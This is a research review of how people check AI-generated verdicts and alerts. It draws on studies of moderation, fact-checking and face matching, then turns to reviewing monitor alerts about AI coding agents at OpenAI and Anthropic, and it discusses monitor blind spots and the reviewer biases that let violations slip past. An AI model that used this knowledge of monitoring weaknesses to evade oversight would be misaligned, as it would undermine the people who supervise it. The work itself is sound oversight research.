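Overall accuracy is a weak measure here because 90% of the posts were violations. Someone who marked every post as a violation would have been right 90% of the time, and the best moderator working from the post alone was right 92% of the time. Crowd workers supplied the answers used for scoring, so a professional who disagreed with them may sometimes have been right.

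A moderator can read a whole post in seconds and see what a tag has left out, but this is much harder with a long log of an agent's actions. Tags also can't mark anything outside the item, so no tag could have shown the reviewer of the database alert that a ticket existed. The moderators said that slang, unfamiliar symbols and missing cultural context made them unsure in their normal work. A past case that used the same slang might help, but the study didn't test this.

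### Two kinds of support for reporting illegal posts

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report has to explain why the content is illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested whether a language model can help people do this. They recruited people in Germany online and analysed results from 450 of them, after excluding 39 others. Each person looked through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and reported the illegal ones on a form modelled on Facebook's, which lists offences in German criminal law.

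One group of 150 had no help from AI. A second group saw a conventional explanation, which highlighted one offence and gave a short rationale for it. The third group used what the researchers call Evaluative AI, which set out arguments for and against several offences and highlighted nothing.

Both kinds of support were right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. The researchers created three kinds of error. A near-miss pointed to a closely related offence, an overbreadth error to a related but broader one, and an out-of-scope error to an irrelevant one. In the Evaluative AI group, the wrong offence came with stronger arguments than the others.

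When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people with Evaluative AI chose the right offence, compared with 46.0% of people with a conventional explanation. The percentages in the table are estimates from the published odds ratios and group sizes, and are not adjusted for differences between the legal cases.

| Kind of error | Example, for a post that incites hatred | Right with conventional explanation | Right with Evaluative AI |
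|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | Public incitement to crime | About 23% | About 77% |
| Overbreadth | Defamation of a religion | About 45% | About 78% |
| Out-of-scope | Forgery of data | About 76% | About 70% |

Plausible but wrong offences misled people most, and about three quarters of people answered incorrectly when one came with a rationale. Most people noticed an irrelevant offence without needing arguments about the alternatives. Sekwenz and colleagues say Evaluative AI had an advantage for every kind of error, but their statistical model implies no advantage for out-of-scope errors.

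When the AI was right, people chose the right offence 82.0% of the time with Evaluative AI and 86.7% with the conventional explanation, though this difference could be chance. If it is real, Evaluative AI produces more right answers overall than the conventional explanation only when more than about 14% of the AI's suggestions are wrong. People also took longer with Evaluative AI, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204.

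Evaluative AI also didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports. Two trained raters scored the reasons for legal completeness and depth, and found no reliable difference between the three groups. Evaluative AI didn't make people more restrained either. When the AI had suggested an overly broad offence, 92% of people with Evaluative AI asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81% of the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

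The experiment can't show whether either format helps people recognise false alarms, because the AI commented only on illegal posts and the researchers excluded people who reported harmless ones. The experiment also can't show why Evaluative AI worked, because that format both added arguments for other offences and removed the recommendation. A review tool could add such arguments but couldn't remove the recommendation, since a reviewer always knows that the monitor has flagged the item.

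### Convincing rationales for wrong verdicts

Fact-checking studies come closer to the reviewer's problem, because people have to decide whether an AI's verdict is true. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as misleading as possible. Each of five groups, with 16 people in each, saw different support:

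- The claim alone.
- The ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia.
- A short rationale by ChatGPT that said whether the claim was true and why.
- Two ChatGPT rationales, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.
- The ten passages together with the single rationale.

ChatGPT based its rationales on the same ten passages, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time. People were right 74% of the time with the rationale, 73% with the passages and 59% with the claim alone. They took about 1 minute per claim with the rationale and 2.5 minutes with the passages. The rationale looks better on average, but results differed greatly between right and wrong rationales.

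In the table, sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) are calculated from the two percentages, counting agreement with a correct verdict as a hit. For groups that never saw ChatGPT's single verdict, the measures show how closely their answers matched it. A lower c means more agreement.

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Right when it was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
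| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Rationale | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Rationales for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and rationale | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

When the rationale was wrong, people were less accurate than a coin toss. Rationales still had some use, since d' was higher with them than with the claim alone. Compared with the passages, though, they mainly made people more willing to agree with ChatGPT. The groups were small, so the differences in d' between the four kinds of support may well be due to chance.

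Whether reviewers do better with rationales or source passages depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with passages, rationales raise accuracy by 8 percentage points when the AI's verdict is right and lower it by 19 when the verdict is wrong, so the two formats are equally accurate when about 30% of verdicts are wrong. In the earlier example of 244 alerts, 82% were false. If reviewers behaved like these participants, they would judge about 44% of those alerts correctly with rationales and 58% with source passages. Dismissing every alert would be correct 82% of the time, so these figures are useful only for comparing the two formats.

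People who rejected a wrong rationale had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT denied the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Reviewers can't count on newer models to make mistakes this easy to spot. When people also had the passages, they mostly used those to catch the error.

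A rationale's accuracy also depends on the documents behind it. ChatGPT's verdict was right 80% of the time when the ten passages included all the necessary evidence, and 68% of the time when something was missing. The rationale for the database alert was likewise wrong because the monitor had never read the ticket.

Showing rationales for both sides removed most of the overreliance, but people then accepted fewer correct verdicts. ChatGPT could argue well for either side. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, it wrote one confident paragraph that put him third and another that put him fifth. People had to decide which argument was stronger, and they often went by which sounded more convincing, which led some to choose the wrong side.

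### Evidence with and without the AI's conclusion

The four kinds of support in that study differed in several ways at once. A larger Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), separated the parts of an AI's output more carefully. Its AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, while people working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

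A majority vote of unaided people was still more accurate than the AI on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower (71.3% versus 60.5%). The researchers therefore tested ways of helping people with these sentences. One group had no help, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output, with about 72 people in each group.

Only one format significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences. It showed the search results and the selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. The evidence didn't lower accuracy when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided).

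Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help, and the two effects cancelled out. This result fits the study by Si and colleagues, although the fact-checker was better and its quotations were always genuine.

One group saw a debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts, with evidence for each. They did as well as unaided people, whether the AI was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the debate. Two-sided arguments worked very well for choosing between offences and reduced overreliance on ChatGPT, but made no difference here.

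The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. Some of the change may have come from weaker participants dropping out, but experienced reviewers may still gain little from support that helps beginners. Wrong tags didn't harm the Snapchat moderators, perhaps because they could check the tags against the whole post.

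*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people the AI's two most likely answers on 122 items where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right. It also rose by 5.3 points on items the AI got wrong, but that increase was not significant. Showing the top two answers wouldn't help with alerts, because the only possible answers are "violation" and "no violation".

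*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking an AI's answers against a document. A written explanation made people accept more answers and trust the AI more, even though they trusted the explanation no more than the document. Showing the most relevant passages made people accept fewer answers, with some tendency to reject correct ones. Showing evidence without a conclusion can therefore make people rely too little on the AI, which for alert reviewers would mean dismissing real violations.

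### Written descriptions and similar photographs of birds

None of the studies above showed people similar examples, but *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) gave similar photographs to 67 people and written explanations to another 69. Everyone named 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about the other six. In each group of six, three explanations were correct and three were incorrect, so people sometimes saw an incorrect explanation for a correct answer.

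The written explanation was one sentence from a model, such as a description of a grey-headed, yellow-bellied bird with a striped breast. The researchers counted it as incorrect if it misdescribed the species the AI had named. The photographs were the three most similar in the AI's training data, shown without species names. The researchers counted them as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the AI's answer. For example, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

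Final accuracy was similar for both formats. The 83 people who had done well on a test of bird knowledge reached 56.9% with written explanations and 55.4% with photographs. The other 53 reached 45.8% and 43.0%. The gaps between formats are small enough to be chance, and Morrison and colleagues don't conclude that either format is better.

However, incorrect photographs affected people much more than incorrect sentences did. When the AI was right and a non-expert's first answer was wrong, the non-expert switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points less often if the photographs showed other species, but only 3 points less often if the sentence was incorrect. People can see when three photographs don't match the bird, but they have to know the species to notice a false detail in a sentence. A reviewer might therefore doubt a true alert shown with badly chosen precedents, even though they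 wouldn't have noticed a mistake in a written rationale.

The same sensitivity helped experts when the AI was wrong. They kept their own correct answer 57% of the time when the photographs showed other species, but only 29% when all the photographs showed the species the AI had wrongly named. Incorrect sentences made no significant difference. In earlier bird trials, showing examples of only the predicted species also made people more likely to accept a wrong label.

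Morrison and colleagues conclude that examples are more deceptive than written explanations, but this depends on how they measure deception. They take the change in how often people accept right advice and the change in how often they resist wrong advice, and combine the two as a distance. For experts shown photographs, this is

√(0.16² + 0.28²) = 0.32

compared with 0.11 for written explanations. The 0.16 is harmful, because incorrect photographs led experts to accept less of the AI's good advice. But the 0.28 comes from experts resisting bad advice more often when the photographs didn't support it, which is what a reviewer should do. The score therefore shows how strongly an explanation affects people, not how often it misleads them.

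*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same experiment, says only that examples "can be" more deceptive. It suggests that visible mismatches may lead people to doubt the AI and return to their own judgment. Experts switched to correct advice more often with photographs, and non-experts more often with text. People who described themselves as verbal thinkers tended to do better with text.

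Careful wording doesn't seem to solve the problem. The first analysis compared explanations that used "definitely" when naming a bird's species with ones that used "might be". The wording had no measurable effect on whether people followed the AI.

### From these results to precedents

The bird trial is the most direct evidence on written rationales and precedents, but neither its photographs nor its sentences resemble what a modern review tool would show. The photographs lacked species names and any record of the AI's past answers, so they were not precedents. The sentences described features of a species but gave no argument about the particular bird. Case Law Grounding used labelled precedents but compared them with written rules, not rationales. We therefore don't know whether labelled precedents help reviewers catch more of a monitor's mistakes than a rationale from a current language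 model would.

The argument for showing reviewers precedents is an inference from the fact-checking studies. People caught more errors when they saw source material than when they saw the AI's argument, and a precedent with an adjudicated label is also information that the monitor didn't write. A language model can argue convincingly for either verdict on almost any alert, as ChatGPT did for Joe Torre's ranking, but it can only provide a real past session in which reviewers dismissed a similar alert if one exists.

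One weakness of this inference is that a source passage is about the claim itself, while a precedent is about a different item. For the database alert, the ticket is the equivalent of a source passage and settles the question. The earlier session only suggests that a ticket might exist. A tool that can find the ticket should show it before any precedent. Precedents would be more useful when nobody knows in advance which document matters.

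The other weak point is that the most successful format in the DeepMind study left out the AI's verdict, whereas precedents appear beside the monitor's verdict. If the precedents' outcomes all agree with that verdict, reviewers may accept the monitor's mistakes as readily as they would with a written rationale. Showing two precedents with opposite outcomes is closer to Evaluative AI, which helped people with the errors that misled them most, but the debate format in the DeepMind study shows that seeing both sides doesn't always help.

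A moderator who spends 18 seconds on a post has no time to read two past cases, so well-made tags would be more useful. Reviewers who have several minutes per alert could compare cases, but adding a written rationale may not save them time. In the study by Si and colleagues, adding a rationale to the passages saved none. When the rationale was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, the study did not clearly establish that difference, but a company should test past cases with and without a rationale before showing reviewers both.

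## Automation bias in checks of face recognition matches

A reviewer may accept a wrong verdict because the mistake is hard to see, or because the verdict is persuasive. Researchers have measured both effects in people checking whether two photographs matched by face recognition software show the same person. Untrained people who didn't know the software's verdict recognised about 80% of its most convincing mistakes. In another experiment, people who had judged a pair correctly changed their answer about 40% of the time after seeing a wrong verdict. None of these experiments included similar past cases, but they suggest when such cases might reduce automation bias and when they might make it worse.

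### Fewer false matches, but harder ones

Face recognition software turns two photographs into lists of numbers, compares the lists and gives the pair a similarity score. It declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a higher threshold produces fewer false matches.

Edakoth and colleagues tested four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that would produce one false match in every 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons of different people. From each of the three score ranges between these thresholds, they took three of the highest-scoring pairs of different people. They then added three pairs of the same person, for a total of 12 pairs per algorithm. Each of the 801 volunteers judged the pairs from one algorithm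 on a seven-point scale of certainty, with no training and no time limit. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different people".

The table applies their results to a million comparisons of different people. The middle recognition rate is calculated from the published d' and c.

| Range of false match rates | False matches | Recognised by reviewers | Missed by reviewers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
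| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 91.5% | 77 | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | About 90% | 9 | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 79% | 2 | 1.24 |

Raising the threshold removes the lowest-scoring false matches first. Many of these pair people who look only somewhat alike, so a reviewer would have caught them anyway. The remaining false matches are the closest lookalikes. People's judgments of similarity partly overlap with those of algorithms. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of about 0.5 between people's similarity ratings and a system's scores for photographs of the same person.

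Strict settings make human review less effective for each remaining error, as Edakoth and colleagues warn, but far fewer errors get past both the software and the reviewer. At the loosest threshold, reviewers would miss about 88 of the false matches in the table, compared with 2 at a threshold of 1 in 100,000. At the strictest setting, detection rates fell from 91.5% to 79%, so the share of missed errors more than doubled. The paper mistakenly states that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

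Reviewers also rejected a third of the pairs that showed the same person. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. But nearly all matches at a border are genuine, so even at a much lower rate, reviewers would stop many more honest travellers than impostors.

In the strictest range, the share of false matches that reviewers recognised varied by algorithm, from 71% for one to about 83% for two others, and d' ranged from 1.06 to 1.44. The algorithms were about equally accurate, so a buyer could reasonably prefer one whose errors people catch more often. However, each algorithm contributed only three false matches in this range, so one unusually close pair of lookalikes could explain much of the difference.

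Better monitors could make precedents less useful in the same way. As a monitor stops making obvious mistakes, its remaining false alarms will look more like real violations. The past cases most similar to a false alarm will then more often be real violations, and showing them could persuade a reviewer to uphold it.

### How a verdict changes people's answers

The volunteers in that study never saw the algorithm's verdict, so their mistakes weren't automation bias. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 people earlier decisions about pairs of faces. These decisions influenced people's own judgments, whether they were labelled as a computer's or a person's. A past human ruling shown as a precedent might therefore influence a reviewer as much as the monitor's verdict does.

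Face recognition software influences people's decisions more when faces are harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks covered part of the face. If close lookalikes have the same effect, people will rely most on the software for the false matches they are least able to recognise.

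Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how often people abandon a right answer. Their 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the photographs disappeared, participants said whether the faces matched, saw the face recognition system's answer and then answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, which meant six errors across the 78 pairs.

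People's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% when they saw the system's verdict, still well below the system's own accuracy. In the six cases where the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by about 45% of its starting value if they had seen the faces for two or five seconds, and by 31% if they had seen them for ten. The published counts imply that people adopted the system's answer in about half of the disagreements where it was right and about 40% of those where it was wrong. They couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the verdict, so a reviewer who can reopen the evidence might do better.

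People who were unsure changed their answers most often. A wrong verdict from the system changed 33% of the answers that people had called a guess, but only 6.7% of those they were definite about. Unsure reviewers could benefit most from precedents because they have the least evidence of their own, but they are also the least likely to resist misleading precedents.

Showing people more detail about the verdict has had mixed effects. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, one group saw the system's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups had almost identical sensitivity, but people who saw only the verdict leaned more towards answering "match". People who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold. The system made no mistakes, so the study can't show whether scores help people catch errors.

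In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 75 people the verdicts of a system that sometimes made mistakes, with and without a similarity percentage. The percentage raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point, only because it helped people when the system was right. It didn't help them when the system was wrong. Showing a similarity percentage beside each past case may have the same limitation, since a high figure means that two items are alike in the ways the software measures, not that they should have the same outcome.

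### Following wrong verdicts and missing unflagged problems

Much of the classic research on automation bias used simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it.

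In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over eight simulated flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Overall, though, the aid raised correct responses from about 84 per 100 events to 89. An organisation that looked only at the total would see this improvement and could overlook the new kinds of error.

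In reviews of monitor alerts, upholding a false alarm is a commission error, and leaving a missed case among the cleared items is an omission error. Similar past cases shown beside an alert can prevent only commission errors. To reduce omission errors, software would have to search the cleared items for close matches to past violations and send the matches to an auditor.

The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the system without consulting readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A well-chosen precedent could reduce the weak form by showing the reviewer a reason for doubt. It would probably help less if the reviewer has already seen such a reason and assumes that the monitor is more reliable.

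### Why experience isn't enough

People who work with a reliable system mostly learn that it is right. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which participants completed a round with only correct advice and received feedback on their answers. Afterwards, the participants relied on the advice more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire that measures this tendency, notes that both experts and novices monitor automated systems too little, especially highly reliable ones.

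Experience in face matching often doesn't improve accuracy either. According to Mueller and colleagues, earlier studies found that passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people. One study found that German passport officers outperformed novices, but those who had been in the job longer did worse, so initial training may have mattered more than practice. Specialist facial examiners, who have formal training, do reliably better. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare.

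Knowledge of the subject reduces automation bias somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with an AI's suggested label. When the label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66.0% of the time and online participants 75.5% of the time.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors, compared error-free advice with advice that contained errors. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. Every doctor had received AI training, so the trial can't show whether training made the effect smaller.

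People may not learn from experience when to doubt a system, because they rarely find out which of its verdicts were wrong. Similar past cases could show them this if the cases have adjudicated labels and include the monitor's past mistakes.

### Rare violations and frequent false alarms

People often miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a face-matching experiment that Mueller and colleagues summarise, people missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only 10% were.

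One explanation is that people shift their criterion toward the answer they expect to be common. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake-ID checks, found more errors on the rarer kind of pair, whether matches or mismatches. Lapses of attention also seem to contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most missed rare targets to people's thoughts drifting from the task.

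Kokje and colleagues found a weaker effect. They gave 78 people verdicts on blocks of face pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches. People leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare, but their accuracy did not fall significantly. Each block had only 40 pairs, so the 5% block contained two mismatches, and the difficulty of those two pairs could have hidden an effect. Participants also received no feedback, unlike those in the earlier experiment that found a large effect.

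Auditors of cleared items face an extreme form of this problem. In the earlier example, a well-targeted audit of 500 sessions would include, on average, about 3.2 violations that the monitor missed. If auditors overlooked 30% of them, as people did in the search experiment, they would recognise about 2.2. Estimates of how many violations a monitor misses should therefore allow for those that auditors read but didn't recognise.

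An alert queue creates a different problem, because people learn to discount alarms that are usually false. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people who used a collision warning aid in a simulated drone task. When the aid tended to raise false alarms rather than miss dangers, people complied with its warnings less often but relied on it more when it gave no warning. A monitor that flags too much might likewise lead reviewers to dismiss its alerts too readily while trusting the items it clears.

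Both effects would push reviewers towards dismissing alerts in the earlier queue of 244, where only 18% were true. Reviewers would then dismiss more real violations, even if their ability to tell true alerts from false ones did not change.

Precedents drawn from such a queue would mostly be dismissed alerts, which could strengthen this tendency. Deliberately including upheld alerts would counteract it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven methods of helping people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with many targets and feedback on people's answers, but it also increased false alarms. A practice set of precedents with many confirmed violations might work similarly, with the same risk of more false alarms.

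### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Seeing advice first can influence how people look at the evidence. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgment. Asking people to decide first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think instead of automatically accepting advice.

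According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three of them failed to reduce bias in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding before seeing a verdict doesn't remove the verdict's influence either. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, all the people who gave up right answers had decided first.

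These steps also take time and can frustrate reviewers. One extra minute on each of 244 alerts would add about four hours of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Reviewers under pressure might enter an arbitrary first answer just to see the verdict.

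Another difficulty in alert review is that an item's presence in the queue reveals that the monitor flagged it. A company could hide this by mixing in sessions the monitor cleared. Adding 244 harmless cleared sessions to the 244 alerts would make the reviewer's first judgment more independent, but it would double the reading and cut the share of violations from 18% to 9%. The lower share could make reviewers miss more violations.

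Extra steps can even increase automation bias if they make one answer more work than the other. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

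A review tool that requires a written reason only for dismissing alerts could similarly lead reviewers to uphold more of them. Requiring the same effort for both answers would avoid this. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference in the experiment, so paying reviewers more for accuracy may not offset the effect of a badly designed form.

Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. Precedents may be most useful for this last kind of mistake, because a past case can show how a rule applies, whereas a reviewer checking a copied digit only needs to see the source.

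Simple warnings have limited effects. In another of Skitka's flight experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did a second person. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, while those with ordinary training followed 3.84. But the lesson did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check.

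More information doesn't reliably help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of decisions. Correct advice accounted for 20.8 percentage points of this and incorrect advice for only 9.7. More detailed advice and written explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. In five studies summarised in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Precedents that require reviewers to read two more long logs would often make checking no easier than judging the alert alone.

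### Precedents chosen to match the verdict

Whether precedents reduce automation bias depends partly on how the software chooses them. Suppose a tool shows the three past alerts most similar to the new one, whatever their outcomes. For a true alert, each of the three has a 70% chance of being one that careful reviewers upheld. For a false alarm, the chance is 30%. If the three outcomes are independent, then all three will be upheld alerts

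- with a true alert, 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and
- with a false alarm, 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time.

Three upheld precedents are therefore about 12.7 times as likely beside a true alert as beside a false one. In the queue with 45 true alerts and 199 false ones, they would raise the chance that the new alert is true from 18% to

(45 × 0.343) / (45 × 0.343 + 199 × 0.027) = 74%

Now suppose the tool searches only for past alerts that reviewers upheld, because it is meant to explain why the monitor flagged the item. It will always show three upheld alerts, so their outcomes carry no information, and the chance that the new alert is true stays at 18%. But the screen looks the same as before, so a reviewer who doesn't know how the tool chose the precedents could be 74% sure that the alert is true.

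The bird trials that showed examples from only the predicted species had this weakness. A tool can avoid it by ignoring the monitor's verdict when it searches for past cases, or by always showing the closest upheld alert and the closest dismissed one. With one of each, the reviewer again learns nothing from the outcomes but can compare the facts. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose something similar for medicine. Contrasting explanations would show doctors what to consider instead of recommending one answer.

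A search that ignores the monitor's verdict still depends on the monitor if it uses the monitor's measure of similarity, as in the bird trial with unlabelled photographs. A search based on what the reviewer has noticed would be more independent. In the example of the agent that read a customer database, the reviewer could first record that the engineer's request linked to a ticket. The tool could then search for past sessions with tickets, and might find the one in which a ticket had authorised the access.

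## Reviewing alerts about AI agents, and how precedents could be tested there

AI developers already have people checking alerts about agents, and two research papers from October 2026 deal with parts of that work. Neither paper's main experiments measured whether people made better decisions. The trials that showed people similar examples covered incomes, birds, skin lesions and forum comments, not agent logs. The case for using precedents in agent review is therefore an extrapolation from other tasks, and a company that wanted to rely on them would need to run a trial first.

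### OpenAI's internal coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI was running on its staff's coding agents in March 2026. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session, including the agent's written reasoning and all its tool use, within 30 minutes of the session's end. Suspicious sessions went to two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents.

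In five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real session triggered the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from red-teaming, in which staff test the system by trying to provoke misconduct.

That is about seven alerts a day. At that rate reviewers could spend far longer on each alert than Snapchat's moderators spend on a post, so they would have time to read precedents. But they would have few to read, because an archive of 1,000 alerts becomes small once the tests are removed and the rest are divided by type of conduct.

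OpenAI also said it could not yet confidently measure how many violations the monitor missed in ordinary use. The monitor had flagged every session that employees independently reported, but employees can report only what they notice.

By October the system had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. According to SecurityWeek, a high-priority alert immediately pages security and research staff, who must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

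This rule sets the reviewer's criterion in advance, because any doubt counts in favour of the alert. It also limits what a precedent can do, since a similar session that turned out harmless doesn't prove that the new one is harmless. The precedent may still help the responder choose which document to open first. Reading two old logs in full could use up most of the half hour.

### Screening by other models

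Other systems also put a model between the agent and the human reviewer. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, which would add only about 2,600 decisions a year to an archive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of the company's internal use of its models and evaluations of that monitoring.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a monitor for a different problem, people who misuse Anthropic's Claude models. After each response, the software asks Claude to assess the conversation and give the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Language-model monitors can therefore supply a short written rationale at almost no extra cost, and precedents would have to be more useful to reviewers than that rationale.

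The model Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between the two monitors, so a harmless conversation that both flagged would count as a success. Neither monitor's verdicts could therefore serve as adjudicated labels.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks actions before they happen. OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and has to ask the user before doing anything outside it. With auto-review, a second agent decides in the user's place. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval, and the second agent approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer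 alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

People therefore made 3 decisions instead of 720. Those three would make a poor archive of precedents, because they cover only actions that the second agent refused and Codex could not replace. A user's permission also applies to only one task, so it doesn't make the action acceptable for everyone else's agents. Someone would have to sample the 713 approvals to find wrong ones.

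### Ranking likely false alarms

The order of alerts matters when there are more than people can read. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) built software that puts the alerts most likely to be false alarms first. They tested it on 510 alerts from three monitors, in four combinations of monitor and benchmark. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across these combinations. These shares depend on how many unsafe sessions the benchmarks contain, so they aren't estimates of the share in a company's queue.

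The software learns from unlabelled alerts and, for each combination, 40 sessions that the monitor cleared and someone verified as safe. Simply training a classifier to separate the two groups would teach it that false alarms among the alerts are unsafe, so Yan and colleagues reduce the penalty on alerts that look like they might be safe. They also adjust the verified sessions to resemble ones that the monitor only just cleared. Finally, they combine the rankings of several models and refine the result by comparing related alerts.

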